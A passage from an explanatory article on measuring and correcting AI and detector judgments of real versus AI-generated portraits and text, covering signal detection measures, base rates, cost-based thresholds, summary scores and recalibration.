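| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

The average criterion was close to zero in every group. Older participants made more errors, but about equally on photographs and fakes. Overall, participants correctly judged 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the fakes.

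Opus 4.8 shows how much a strong leaning can lower accuracy. Its d′ is about the same as that of people in their fifties, but it got 64.0% of the portraits right, compared with their 71.8%. Its balanced accuracy is slightly lower than that of people in their sixties, even though its d′ is higher.

Kim and colleagues conclude that people balance suspicion and trust in a way the models do not. But they compare individual models with averages of up to 764 people. If some participants flagged far too readily and others far too rarely, their criteria would cancel out in the average. A fairer comparison would show how widely the criterion varied from person to person, though 20 portraits per person would give only a rough estimate of each person's criterion.

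The number of portraits also complicates the comparison of d′. After the log-linear correction, someone who judged all 20 portraits perfectly would get a d′ of 3.38, so no participant could have reached Fable's 3.41. Kim and colleagues also pooled the answers of all participants in their twenties, which avoids this cap and gives a d′ of 2.41. Even the cautious estimate of Fable's d′, 2.75, is higher. Sol's balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on such corrections, was 4.3 points above the average for people in their twenties.

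The decline with age is harder to interpret. Participants volunteered through online communities and social media, and only 79 were in their sixties. About four-fifths used a phone. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users but by 0.23 among computer users, so small screens may explain part of the decline. However, few older people took the test on a computer.

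### Running the test again

A judge's score can change because the tester altered something or because the model doesn't always answer the same way. Kim and colleagues ran the whole test five more times on every model, each time with four different labelled examples. Averaged across the models, 25.7% of verdicts changed at least once in the six runs.

The examples did not cause all of this variation. Four of the June models also repeated the first run with the same examples, which shows how much their answers vary even when the examples stay the same. Each figure below compares two runs, so it is lower than a figure for six runs would be.

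| Model | Verdicts that changed with different examples | Verdicts that changed with the same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.4% | 11.6% |

For Sonnet and Qwen, switching to different examples changed about four times as many verdicts as repeating the run with the same ones. For the two OpenAI models, it changed only slightly more, so most of their instability would have occurred with the same examples. The repeat came 15 days after the first run, and the companies may have updated something in between. None of the July models was rerun with the same examples. Fable changed the fewest verdicts over the six runs, 11.4%, but nobody can say how much of that was random variation.

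The June leaders also looked better in a single run than they did over several. GPT-5.5, Qwen and Sonnet scored about 87% in the main run but averaged about 84% over the five others. This tends to happen when a ranking picks out the best scores from a single run, since some of the top models got there partly by luck. GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 72.3% to 89.0%.

The July leaders held up better. Sol averaged 92.1%, despite one run at 84.5%. Fable averaged 91.9%, and the main run was its worst. To reach that average, Fable can't have flagged more than about 16% of the photographs in the other five runs, even if it caught every fake. The main run's 22.7% therefore overstates how often it usually flagged photographs. If it caught every fake in the other runs, its criterion would still be around −0.85, a strong lean towards "AI".

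A model's score can stay steady while its verdicts change. Over the five runs, the scores of two weaker models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 Flash, had standard deviations of less than a point, yet 29% and 32% of their verdicts changed. The scores stayed steady because about as many verdicts went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This makes little difference to someone who needs only an overall accuracy figure, but someone who asks about one photograph could get the opposite answer the next day.

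A tester can easily separate these effects by running the unchanged test twice before varying anything. If 9% of verdicts change between identical runs, a new prompt that changes 11% of them probably had very little effect.

### Confidence ratings

Confidence ratings are useful if they match how often the judge is right and are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Most of the June models met neither condition. Llama 4 Maverick's confidence averaged 87.5%, but its balanced accuracy was 58.3%. Most of the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Sonnet did best on this measure, with a difference of 7.8 points.

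The July models did better. Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its balanced accuracy, and Fable's was 5.7 points below its own. Confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones by 8.5 points for Sol, 9.3 points for Fable and 12.4 points for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

Kim and colleagues also report the Brier score, which combines accuracy and confidence. It is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence in each answer, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. Fable scored 0.070 and Sol 0.073, compared with 0.098 for the best June model and 0.437 for Llama.

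Much of this improvement comes from getting more answers right. Fable was right on 183 of the 198 portraits, or 92.4%. If it had given a confidence rating of 92.4% every time, its Brier score would also have been 0.070, so by this measure its actual ratings were no more useful than a constant. Sol would have scored 0.083 with a constant rating, so its actual ratings improved its score slightly.

Even so, Fable's ratings may contain some useful information. All 15 of its errors in the main run were false alarms, and on average it was less confident in them than in its right answers. Acting only on its more confident flags might therefore prevent some false alarms. The published averages can't confirm this, because the average for right answers combines fakes that Fable caught with photographs it correctly passed. Kim and colleagues released each verdict with its confidence rating, so a tester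 could combine them into one scale of suspicion and plot an ROC curve.

### Stated reasons

When a model calls a portrait fake because the skin is "too smooth", the reason sounds like evidence. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini sort 3,738 such reasons into 15 categories, without telling it which answers were right. GPT-5.4 Mini was one of the tested models, but a simple keyword search gave similar results.

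Almost half of the models' reasons mentioned excessive smoothness. Answers that mentioned it were 24.4 percentage points more accurate than the average answer on fakes, but 77.6 points less accurate on real photographs. The pattern was reversed for answers that mentioned "natural" or "realistic". The models called a portrait smooth when they had judged it fake and natural when they had judged it real, regardless of whether it was actually fake or real.

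Some of this is inevitable, since looking natural is not a reason to call a portrait fake. A stricter test compares answers that share a verdict. Among the "AI" verdicts, those that mentioned smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that didn't. Among the "real" verdicts, those that mentioned skin texture were right 25.9 points more often. The reasons therefore carried some information beyond the verdict, but these figures combine all 19 models, and the same gains could appear if the better models simply mentioned smoothness and texture more often.

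Finding a model's reasons sensible isn't enough to show that its verdict is right. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, had six older models explain their verdicts on ten face images, five times each. One researcher checked the explanations and found none that described a nonexistent flaw. Salamon and her coauthors took this as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning. But the explanations for wrong verdicts seemed just as coherent as those for right ones, so a user couldn't have told them apart.

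A better way to check a reason is to change the feature it mentions and see whether the verdict changes. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) did this with text. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date earlier than the first AI writing tools as proof that a person had written a text. When the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, Opus changed at most four verdicts on who had written the words, no more than when it repeated the test, so its verdicts hardly depended on the dates it cited. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on whether the ideas came from a person or an AI.

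Nobody seems to have tried this with smooth skin, but it would be easy. A tester could slightly blur the skin in real photographs, sharpen it in fakes, and count how many more verdicts change than when the unedited images are judged a second time.

The models also never expressed doubt in their reasons, whereas 49.1% of the human participants said they had relied partly on feeling or intuition. The comparison is loose because people ticked items on a checklist after the test, while the models wrote one sentence per portrait. The models also had instructions to act as careful forensic evaluators, which may have made them less likely to describe an answer as a guess.

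### How far the results apply

The study covers one kind of image, and its fakes come from two generators that were current in July 2025. People and most models detected fewer of the ChatGPT-4o portraits than of the Imagen 3 ones. Sol, for example, detected 80.3% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 93.9% of the Imagen 3 ones, so a different mix of generators would have changed its score.

Newer fakes are probably harder to detect. In tests by Salamon and colleagues, six models averaged 80.6% on faces from the generator Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4%, about the same as guessing, on faces from Gemini 3. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults identify about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney but only 54% of images from generators released since 2025. The 85% that people scored on the portraits is therefore a poor guide to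 how they would do on current fakes.

High accuracy on real images can hide a dedicated detector's failure on new generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 detectors, as released, on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most detectors labelled nearly every image real. One, called SAFE, correctly identified 99.8% of the real images but only 0.2% of the fakes. Changing the thresholds would have helped little, because the detectors' underlying scores barely separated real images from fakes. Training another detector, AIDE, on a small sample of the new images raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 87.1%.

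The portraits were also clean files, all the same size. Gushchin and colleagues found that even mild processing of the kind images undergo online sharply reduced detectors' performance, largely by causing more false alarms on real images. Kim and colleagues also gave photographs and fakes equal weight, so Fable's false alarms would matter much more where fakes are rare.

Contamination is another possible problem because FFHQ is public, the experiment's website has shown the portraits since August 2025, and the released files reveal which ones are fake. Sol raised only one false alarm, which could mean that it learned the photographs in training or that it has real skill. If contamination inflated the models' scores, it would weaken Kim and colleagues' claim that the best models have overtaken people. They argue that it would strengthen their main conclusion, which would be right if they were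 claiming that models still fall short of people.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since July, and a November 2026 study by Desai and colleagues tested several of them on text instead of portraits. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 passed every human-written text and caught 96.5% of the fully AI-generated ones. Opus 5.5 also passed every human text and caught 95.8% of the AI-generated ones. On a larger set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

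The earlier Claude models all leaned towards "AI" when they judged portraits, but these newer ones lean slightly towards "human" when they judge text. The models, the prompts and the material all differ, so the cause is unclear. Someone who wants to use Fable 5.2 to check portraits can't assume that it no longer has Fable 5's bias towards "AI", and would need to test it on real photographs.

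## Setting the threshold from base rates and costs

Claude Fable 5 had the highest d′ of the 19 models that judged portraits, yet it flagged almost a quarter of the real photographs as fake. Whether such a judge is fit for use depends partly on what share of the items it judges are fake and how much harm each kind of error does, and d′ measures neither. A tester who can estimate both can calculate the best threshold and see how far the judge's threshold is from it.

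### Precision when fakes are rare

Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives 10,000 images, of which 200 are fake. The base rate, meaning the share of fakes among the items the judge meets, is 2%. The judge catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 13% of the genuine images, which is about the average false-alarm rate that Blachez and colleagues found for five detectors on photographs of the Iran war. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really fake:

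precision = correct flags / all flags = 180 / (180 + 1,274) = 12%

Seven in eight flags are wrong, even though the judge correctly identifies 90% of fakes and 87% of genuine images. There are 49 genuine images for every fake, so a 13% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are fakes. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase precision only to 14%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while keeping the hit rate at 90% would increase precision to 65%, with 98 false alarms per 10,000 images.

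On a test set with equal numbers of genuine and fake images, the original judge would have a precision of 87%, and its developer could advertise that figure without lying. A buyer can correct it with the two error rates, which do carry over to a different base rate as long as the items are similar:

odds that a flagged item is fake = (fake share / genuine share) × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

For the picture desk, this is 1/49 × 0.90/0.13, or 0.14, which means about one fake for every seven genuine images among the flags.

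The base rate of fakes depends on how items reach the judge. When X users asked Grok to verify posts, it judged only about half of them true, so fakes may be common among items that people doubt. Fakes are probably much rarer on a platform that scans every upload.

Counting a detector's flags is a poor way to estimate the base rate. The judge on the picture desk flags 14.5% of the images, seven times the true share of fakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) lists two recent studies of AI text on the web, one of them by the Pew Research Center, that corrected for neither false alarms nor misses. The correction itself is simple:

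base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right error rates, this gives (14.5 − 13) / (90 − 13), or 2%. If the tester believed the false-alarm rate was 12%, the estimate would be 3.3%, and at 14% it would be 0.7%. So when fakes are rare, the tester needs a very good estimate of the false-alarm rate on the same kind of material. For web pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates this rate from pages published before 2022, which almost certainly contain no text from modern chatbots. For photographs, it may be easier to have people investigate a random sample, although 1,000 images would contain only about 20 fakes.

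### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

A judge should choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the probability that an item is fake, given everything the judge has observed about it. C_FA is the extra cost of flagging a genuine item rather than passing it, and C_miss is the extra cost of passing a fake rather than flagging it. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

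(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If wrongly flagging something real is as bad as missing a fake, the judge should flag anything more likely than not to be fake. A university that considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as a missed AI essay should flag an essay only if the probability that AI wrote it is above 20/21, or about 95%. A company that loses 200 times as much from a fraudulent payment as from an unnecessary call back should flag any request with more than about a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent.

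This cut-off applies to each item, while precision is an average over all the flags. A judge with 65% precision may be right about nearly all the items it rates most suspicious and wrong about most of the flagged items it rates least suspicious. If false flags and misses are equally harmful, flagging those least suspicious items does more harm than good, even though most of the judge's flags are correct.

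Many judges can't report a trustworthy probability, so it helps to separate the evidence in the item from the base rate. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence. It is how many times more often a fake would produce that level of suspicion than a genuine item would. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is fake are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The judge should therefore flag an item when its likelihood ratio exceeds

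β = (genuine share / fake share) × (C_FA / C_miss)

With 2% fakes and equal costs, β is 49. An image has to look 49 times more typical of fakes than of genuine images before flagging it is worthwhile, because genuine images are 49 times more common.

If suspicion follows two bell curves with equal spreads, β translates directly into a criterion. On a scale whose zero is the midpoint between the curves, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point x is d′ × x. It reaches ln β at

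c* = ln β / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the same formula and note that a criterion can be optimal only for a particular goal. They also show that costs can outweigh the base rate. If fakes were twice as common as genuine items but a false alarm cost three times as much as a miss, β would be 1.5 and the judge should still lean towards "genuine".

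The formula also shows that moving the threshold helps little when a judge is weak. ScamAI had a d′ of about 1 in the audit by Blachez and colleagues. If 2% of items are fake and both kinds of error cost the same, its best criterion would be about 3.9, and it would catch roughly one fake in 2,500. A judge that weak should pass almost everything, so the newspaper would save money by not using it.

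### One judge at three thresholds

Fable 5's d′ of 3.41 makes it a much better candidate. If its performance on portraits carried over to the picture desk and the two errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be ln 49 / 3.41, or about 1.14. The table shows the bell-curve model's counts for this criterion, the criterion of −0.97 that Kim and colleagues measured, an even-handed criterion, and no judge at all.

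| | Suspicious (c = −0.97) | Even-handed (c = 0) | Cautious (c = 1.14) | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed, out of 200 | 1 | 9 | 57 | 200 |
| Genuine images flagged, out of 9,800 | 2,265 | 432 | 22 | 0 |
| Total errors | 2,266 | 441 | 79 | 200 |
| Precision | 8% | 31% | 87% | – |

The most discerning model in the study would make 11 times as many errors at its measured criterion as someone who accepted every image. At the even-handed setting, it would still make more than twice as many errors as that person. At the cautious setting, it would miss over a quarter of the fakes but make only 79 errors in total.

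Most newspapers would consider a published fake worse than a wasted check, so treating the two errors as equally bad may understate the value of the suspicious setting. It beats accepting everything once a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, although a less suspicious threshold would do better still at that ratio. For −0.97 to be the best criterion, a miss would have to be roughly 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm.

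If the base rate of fakes rose, the best threshold would shift so that the judge said "fake" more readily. With 20% fakes and equal costs, β would be 4 and the best criterion 0.41. A judge with a fixed threshold could therefore suit a newspaper in an ordinary week but be too reluctant to say "fake" during a war, when fakes are far more common.

These calculations rely on the tails of the bell curves, where the portrait test provides almost no evidence. At a criterion of 1.14, the model predicts that Fable would flag about one genuine image in 450, but the test included only 66. Even if Fable passed all 66 at the new threshold, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.5% by the rule of three, which would mean about 440 false alarms on the picture desk rather than 22. Confirming the predicted rate would take about 1,400 genuine images with no false alarms. Heavy retouching or strange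 lighting can make real photographs look very odd, and such photographs could easily be more common than a bell curve predicts.

The figure of 1,300 is just as uncertain. With the cautious estimate of 2.75 for Fable's d′, the cost ratio that justifies its measured threshold would fall below 300, and the best threshold would produce about 130 errors rather than 79. The main conclusion still holds, because the 2,265 false alarms depend on a part of the curve that the test measured.

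GPT-5.6 Sol, which flagged only one of the photographs, is a closer case. At its raw error rates, it would make about 174 errors on the picture desk, fewer than accepting everything would. The log-linear correction raises its false-alarm rate from 1.5% to 2.2% and the estimate to 246 errors, more than accepting everything would. The test therefore can't establish whether using Sol would reduce errors at this base rate.

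### What each summary score assumes

Every score that combines the two error rates rests on assumptions about costs and base rates, often unstated. The next table shows the same settings scored in several ways, again with 2% fakes.

| | Suspicious | Even-handed | Cautious | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.3% | 95.6% | 85.6% | 50.0% |
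| F1 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 86% | 86% | 86% | – |
| Detection cost, equal costs | 11.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Accuracy weights all errors equally and takes the base rate from the test set. If both assumptions fit the intended use, maximizing accuracy gives the right threshold. But accuracy can make a useless judge look excellent, since a judge that accepts everything is 98% accurate here.

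Balanced accuracy gives the fakes as a group the same weight as the genuine items as a group, however rare they are, which is equivalent to setting β at 1. When 2% of the items are fake, this treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which is why balanced accuracy ranks the suspicious setting above the cautious one. It is a reasonable score for comparing judges when nobody knows the base rate, as in the portrait study, but a poor one for choosing a threshold when fakes are rare.

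F1 also implies a cost ratio. It equals twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of fakes. Flagging one more item with probability p of being fake adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. A judge whose best possible F1 is 0.8 therefore scores highest by flagging every item with more than a 40% chance of being fake, as if a miss were 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. If its best possible F1 is 0.2, the cut-off is 10% and the implied ratio is 9. Weak judges thus maximize F1 by flagging items at a lower probability than strong judges do, even though a false alarm does the same harm in both cases.

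F1 also changes with the test's mix of items. The picture desk's original judge, with 90% hits and 13% false alarms, has an F1 of 0.89 when half the items are fake and 0.22 when 2% are. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends F1 or AUC for finding texts that are mostly AI-written, and low false-alarm rates for finding any AI involvement. Matching the score to the purpose is good advice, but someone looking for mostly AI-written texts still has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable, because neither F1 nor AUC sets that limit.

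A detection cost function states its assumptions openly. Tests of speaker recognition, in which a system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, have long used one. The version in the 2024 evaluation plan from NIST (2024), the American standards institute, looks like this when a fake takes the place of the speaker being sought:

cost = C_miss × fake share × miss rate + C_FA × genuine share × false-alarm rate

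NIST divides the result by the cost of the better of two strategies that ignore the recordings, always accepting or always rejecting. A score of 1 therefore means the system does no better than that strategy. The plan sets the cost of each kind of error at 1, calculates one score assuming the speaker is present in 1% of trials and another assuming 0.5%, and averages the two.

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, apply the same idea to faked speech. They assume that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine voice. These assumptions nearly cancel out and give a β of 1.9, so the best judge leans only slightly towards "genuine". About 80% of the recordings in their main evaluation set are fake, but this doesn't distort the score, because the formula uses the assumed 5% instead. (Their "miss" is a rejected genuine voice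 and their "false alarm" an accepted fake, the reverse of the usage here.)

Wang and colleagues report two costs for each system. The minimum cost uses the best threshold, chosen after the right answers are known. The actual cost uses a threshold set in advance from β, assuming the system's scores are accurate likelihood ratios. Wang and colleagues rank systems by the minimum cost, which is fair to developers who haven't tuned their scores. The actual cost should matter more to a buyer, since nobody knows the right answers when choosing a threshold for new recordings.

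The choice of base rate can also affect a ranking. *t-DCF* (2018) rescored the leading entries from two earlier contests in detecting faked voices. At low assumed rates of attack, the systems scored similarly. At higher rates, they ranked differently than in the official results, which used the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent.

### Capping the false-alarm rate

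Reporting the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids having to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The tester sets the threshold so that the judge flags no more than, say, 1% of genuine items, then reports how many fakes it catches. This suits a university that has decided how many false accusations it can tolerate and wants to catch as many AI-written essays as possible within that limit. The score doesn't depend on the judge's own threshold, so it is 86% for all three settings in the table above.

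Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SynCred-Bench*, cap false alarms at 5%. Their fakes are 600 images from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 that imitate official notices, receipts, chat windows and similar documents, some of them made to look scanned or photographed from a screen. The genuine set has 450 real images of the same kinds. Yang and colleagues tested 15 chatbot models and six dedicated detectors, including these:

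| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate under the 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-V | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0% |
| AI-vs-Real | 78.7% | 69.1% | 2.5% |
| Hive | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 16.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 12.7% |

Llama caught the most fakes of all 21 judges at its own threshold, but none when false alarms were capped at 5%. It was probably so confident that many real images were fake that any threshold strict enough to meet the cap also excluded every actual fake. On average, the chatbots caught 31.2% of the fakes at their own thresholds and 10.5% under the cap. Companies have since released stronger models, so these averages are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current chatbots.

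The capped scores have two flaws. First, Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 450 real images they used for scoring, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. Second, a judge that already flagged fewer than 5% of the real images kept its original threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have caught far more than 12.7% of the fakes if they had loosened its threshold until it flagged 5% of the real images, as the cap allowed. The last column therefore compares judges at different false-alarm rates, which puts the cautious ones at a disadvantage.

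A 5% cap is also too loose for many uses. On the picture desk it would permit 490 false alarms, so precision couldn't exceed 29% even if the judge caught all 200 fakes. With a 90% hit rate, 50% precision requires a false-alarm rate of at most 1.8%, and 90% precision requires at most 0.2%.

When 2% of images are fake and both kinds of error count equally, a judge improves on accepting every image only if its hit rate is more than 49 times its false-alarm rate. At the original thresholds, only one of the 21 judges, Hive, meets this condition, and it does so narrowly. It flagged four of the 450 real images as fake and would have failed if it had flagged seven.

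A stricter cap is more common for text. Under the 1% cap in *ARB*, the two best detectors, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 91% and 94% of texts written directly by AI, but only 31% and 15% of human texts that an AI had rewritten. With 2% fakes, Binoculars would have a precision of 66% if all the fakes were written directly by AI, and 24% if they were all AI rewrites of human texts. Capping false alarms doesn't guarantee a particular precision, because precision also depends on how hard the fakes are to catch.

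Allowing more false alarms may not help much with difficult fakes. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of Chinese AI text at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It concludes that allowing a higher rate lets a detector flag text on weaker evidence but can't restore evidence that mixing human and AI writing has removed.

The biggest problem with a cap on false alarms is that a threshold that meets it on one set of texts may exceed it on new material. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set the thresholds of eight text detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of 2,000 human texts, then applied the same thresholds to other collections. On one collection, the false-alarm rates ranged from 3.9% to 30.2%. A university that bought the worst of these detectors for its 5% rate could get six times as many false accusations as it expected.

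Image detectors vary at least as much. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on the photographs in eight public benchmarks. EFFORT's rate ranged from 14% to 98%. OmniAID's averaged only 3.9% but ranged from 0.2% to 9.5%, which on the picture desk would mean anywhere from 20 to 928 false alarms. A promised false-alarm rate is therefore reliable only to the extent that the test photographs resemble the ones the buyer receives.

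### When people can't agree on the costs

Every threshold is the best one for some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, so choosing a threshold implies a ratio even if nobody states one. A common objection is that nobody can say how many wrongly accused students equal one undetected cheat. People do disagree about such questions, and some harms, like damage to a reputation, have no obvious unit. But a newspaper that used Fable at its measured threshold would still be acting as if a miss were about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there believed it.

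The practical answer is to report results over a range of ratios. The table does this for the three settings of the Fable example. Each false alarm counts as 1, and results are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Suspicious | Even-handed | Cautious | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,270 | 440 | 80 | 200 |
| 10 | 2,270 | 520 | 590 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 2,340 | 1,310 | 5,750 | 20,000 |
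| 1,000 | 3,010 | 9,250 | 57,320 | 200,000 |

Of the three settings, the cautious one is best when a miss is less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm, the suspicious one when it is more than about 230 times as bad, and the even-handed one in between. Two editors who put the ratio at 20 and 100 would therefore choose the same setting. If their estimates fell on either side of 8, they would know they had to settle whether the ratio is above or below 8. It may help to ask how many genuine photographs they would have someone check to stop one more fake.

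The same approach works for comparing judges. Take the two invented text detectors whose ROC curves crossed. Detector A caught 60% of fakes at 1% false alarms, and detector B caught 98% at 20%. Since the expected cost is proportional to the miss rate plus β times the false-alarm rate, the two settings are equally good when

0.40 + 0.01β = 0.02 + 0.20β

which gives a β of 2. Suppose that one essay in ten is AI-written. β is then 9 if the two errors are equally bad, and higher if false accusations are worse, so anyone who thinks they are at least as bad as misses should choose detector A. Because β combines the base rate with the costs, a range of values for β also covers uncertainty about how many fakes there are.

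For judges that give probabilities, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes a single score that averages performance over a chosen range of cost ratios. The ordinary Brier score, applied to the probability that an item is fake, in effect averages over every possible ratio, including ones no user would accept. The proposed score leaves those out, and the free software briertools calculates it. The paper also connects this score to decision curve analysis, which plots a test's benefit at each cut-off probability, so readers can look up the result for the costs they think apply.

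Wrongly flagging a photograph of a bombed hospital does more harm than wrongly flagging a holiday snapshot. A range of ratios doesn't capture this difference, because it treats every false alarm as equally bad. Elkan's rule can, because it applies to one item at a time and the costs can differ between items. A newspaper could sort its pictures into groups, such as war photographs and celebrity pictures, and set a threshold for each from that group's costs and base rate.

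## Correcting a judge that flags too much or too little

A tester who has worked out where a judge's threshold should be still has to move it there. The ideal correction changes the criterion and leaves d′ alone, and the tester can calculate its effect in advance. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share (in Excel, =NORM.S.DIST(x,TRUE)):

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

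false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a d′ of 1.27 on the portraits, and raising its c from −1.10 would still leave it a weak judge. Moving c to 0 would cut its false-alarm rate from 68% to 26%, but also its hit rate from 96% to 74%. Moving c to +0.5 would cut the false-alarm rate to 13% and the hit rate to 55%.

### Choosing a new cut-off

The correction is simplest when the judge gives a score, because the tester can choose a new cut-off without touching the judge.

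Image detectors often need this kind of correction. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that detectors tend to call fakes from unfamiliar generators real. They correct this by subtracting one number from every score. To choose it, they estimate the score distributions of real and fake images from a small labeled sample of the new material, then pick the number that minimizes the sum of two error rates, the share of real images called fake and the share of fakes called real. A second version uses the overall distribution of scores and needs no labels.

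Subtracting one number works if, as Yang and her coauthors assume, a new generator lowers the scores of all its fakes by about the same amount. It can't help if the scores of real and fake images overlap almost completely, as they did for most of the detectors that Ding and colleagues ran on recent generators. Minimizing the sum of the error rates suits few uses where fakes are rare, because it is the same as maximizing balanced accuracy, which *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) uses to choose its cut-off.

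How much a new threshold helps depends on how many false alarms the user can accept. In the test by Gushchin and colleagues, the detector LASTED caught only 12% of the fakes at its default threshold. Its AUC was 0.81, which gives a d′ of 1.24 if its scores for real and fake images follow bell curves with equal spreads (d′ = √2 × z(AUC)). A threshold that made the two error rates equal would then catch 73% of the fakes and flag 27% of the real images. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would catch only about 14% of the fakes, hardly more than at its default threshold.

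The tester should choose the cut-off on one set of items and measure the result on another. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of AI-music detectors, uses a calibration set to pick the cut-off that catches the most AI tracks while flagging at most 5% of genuine ones. It keeps that cut-off for all later tests and reports AUC separately, so that a well-placed cut-off isn't mistaken for better detection.

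A small calibration set makes the cut-off unreliable. If a tester sets the cut-off so that the judge flags five of 100 genuine items, the false-alarm rate on new items of the same kind could be about 2% to 11%. On different material it could be higher, as it was for some of the text detectors whose false-alarm rate was capped at 5%.

### A judge that always gives the same answer

Even a judge that gives every item the same verdict may only need a new threshold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked a very small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026). The model answered "yes" every time, which was correct for exactly half of them.

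Before a language model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. The researchers used the gap between "yes" and "no" as a score. The model always favored "yes", but usually more strongly when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.89). A single new cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on kinds of argument not used to choose it. Setting the cut-off at the median score worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

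The new cut-off was chosen for one wording of the question. It was 77% to 83% accurate with other wordings that produced scores at a similar level, and 63% to 75% accurate with those that didn't. A tester who rewrites the prompt should therefore choose the cut-off again.

Villuri and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. Comparing the probes with the word scores shows what kind of repair is possible:

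| Do the word scores separate the classes? | Do the probes? | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A new threshold |
| No | Yes | Access to the model's internals |
| No | No | A better judge |

Many commercial chatbots don't reveal word probabilities. The tester can instead ask for a suspicion rating from 0 to 100 and label as AI every message rated above a chosen cut-off. In Laubrock's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated AI messages from human ones fairly well, but its verdicts were nearly always "human". A cut-off on its ratings could have helped.

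### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a high one it picks less probable words more often. Temperature therefore looks like a possible way to adjust the threshold.

Cacioli tested the idea on three small models, which each answered 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. A model's confidence was the average probability of the words in its answer, and the AUC measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If temperature had moved only the threshold, the AUC would have stayed the same.

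Raising the temperature changed both the AUC and the criterion. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and the set of questions. For Llama-3-Base on the larger set, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and the criterion moved from −2.51 to −1.43. But the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the higher AUC didn't reflect greater knowledge. Temperature had changed the model's answers, and therefore the confidence scores used to calculate the AUC.

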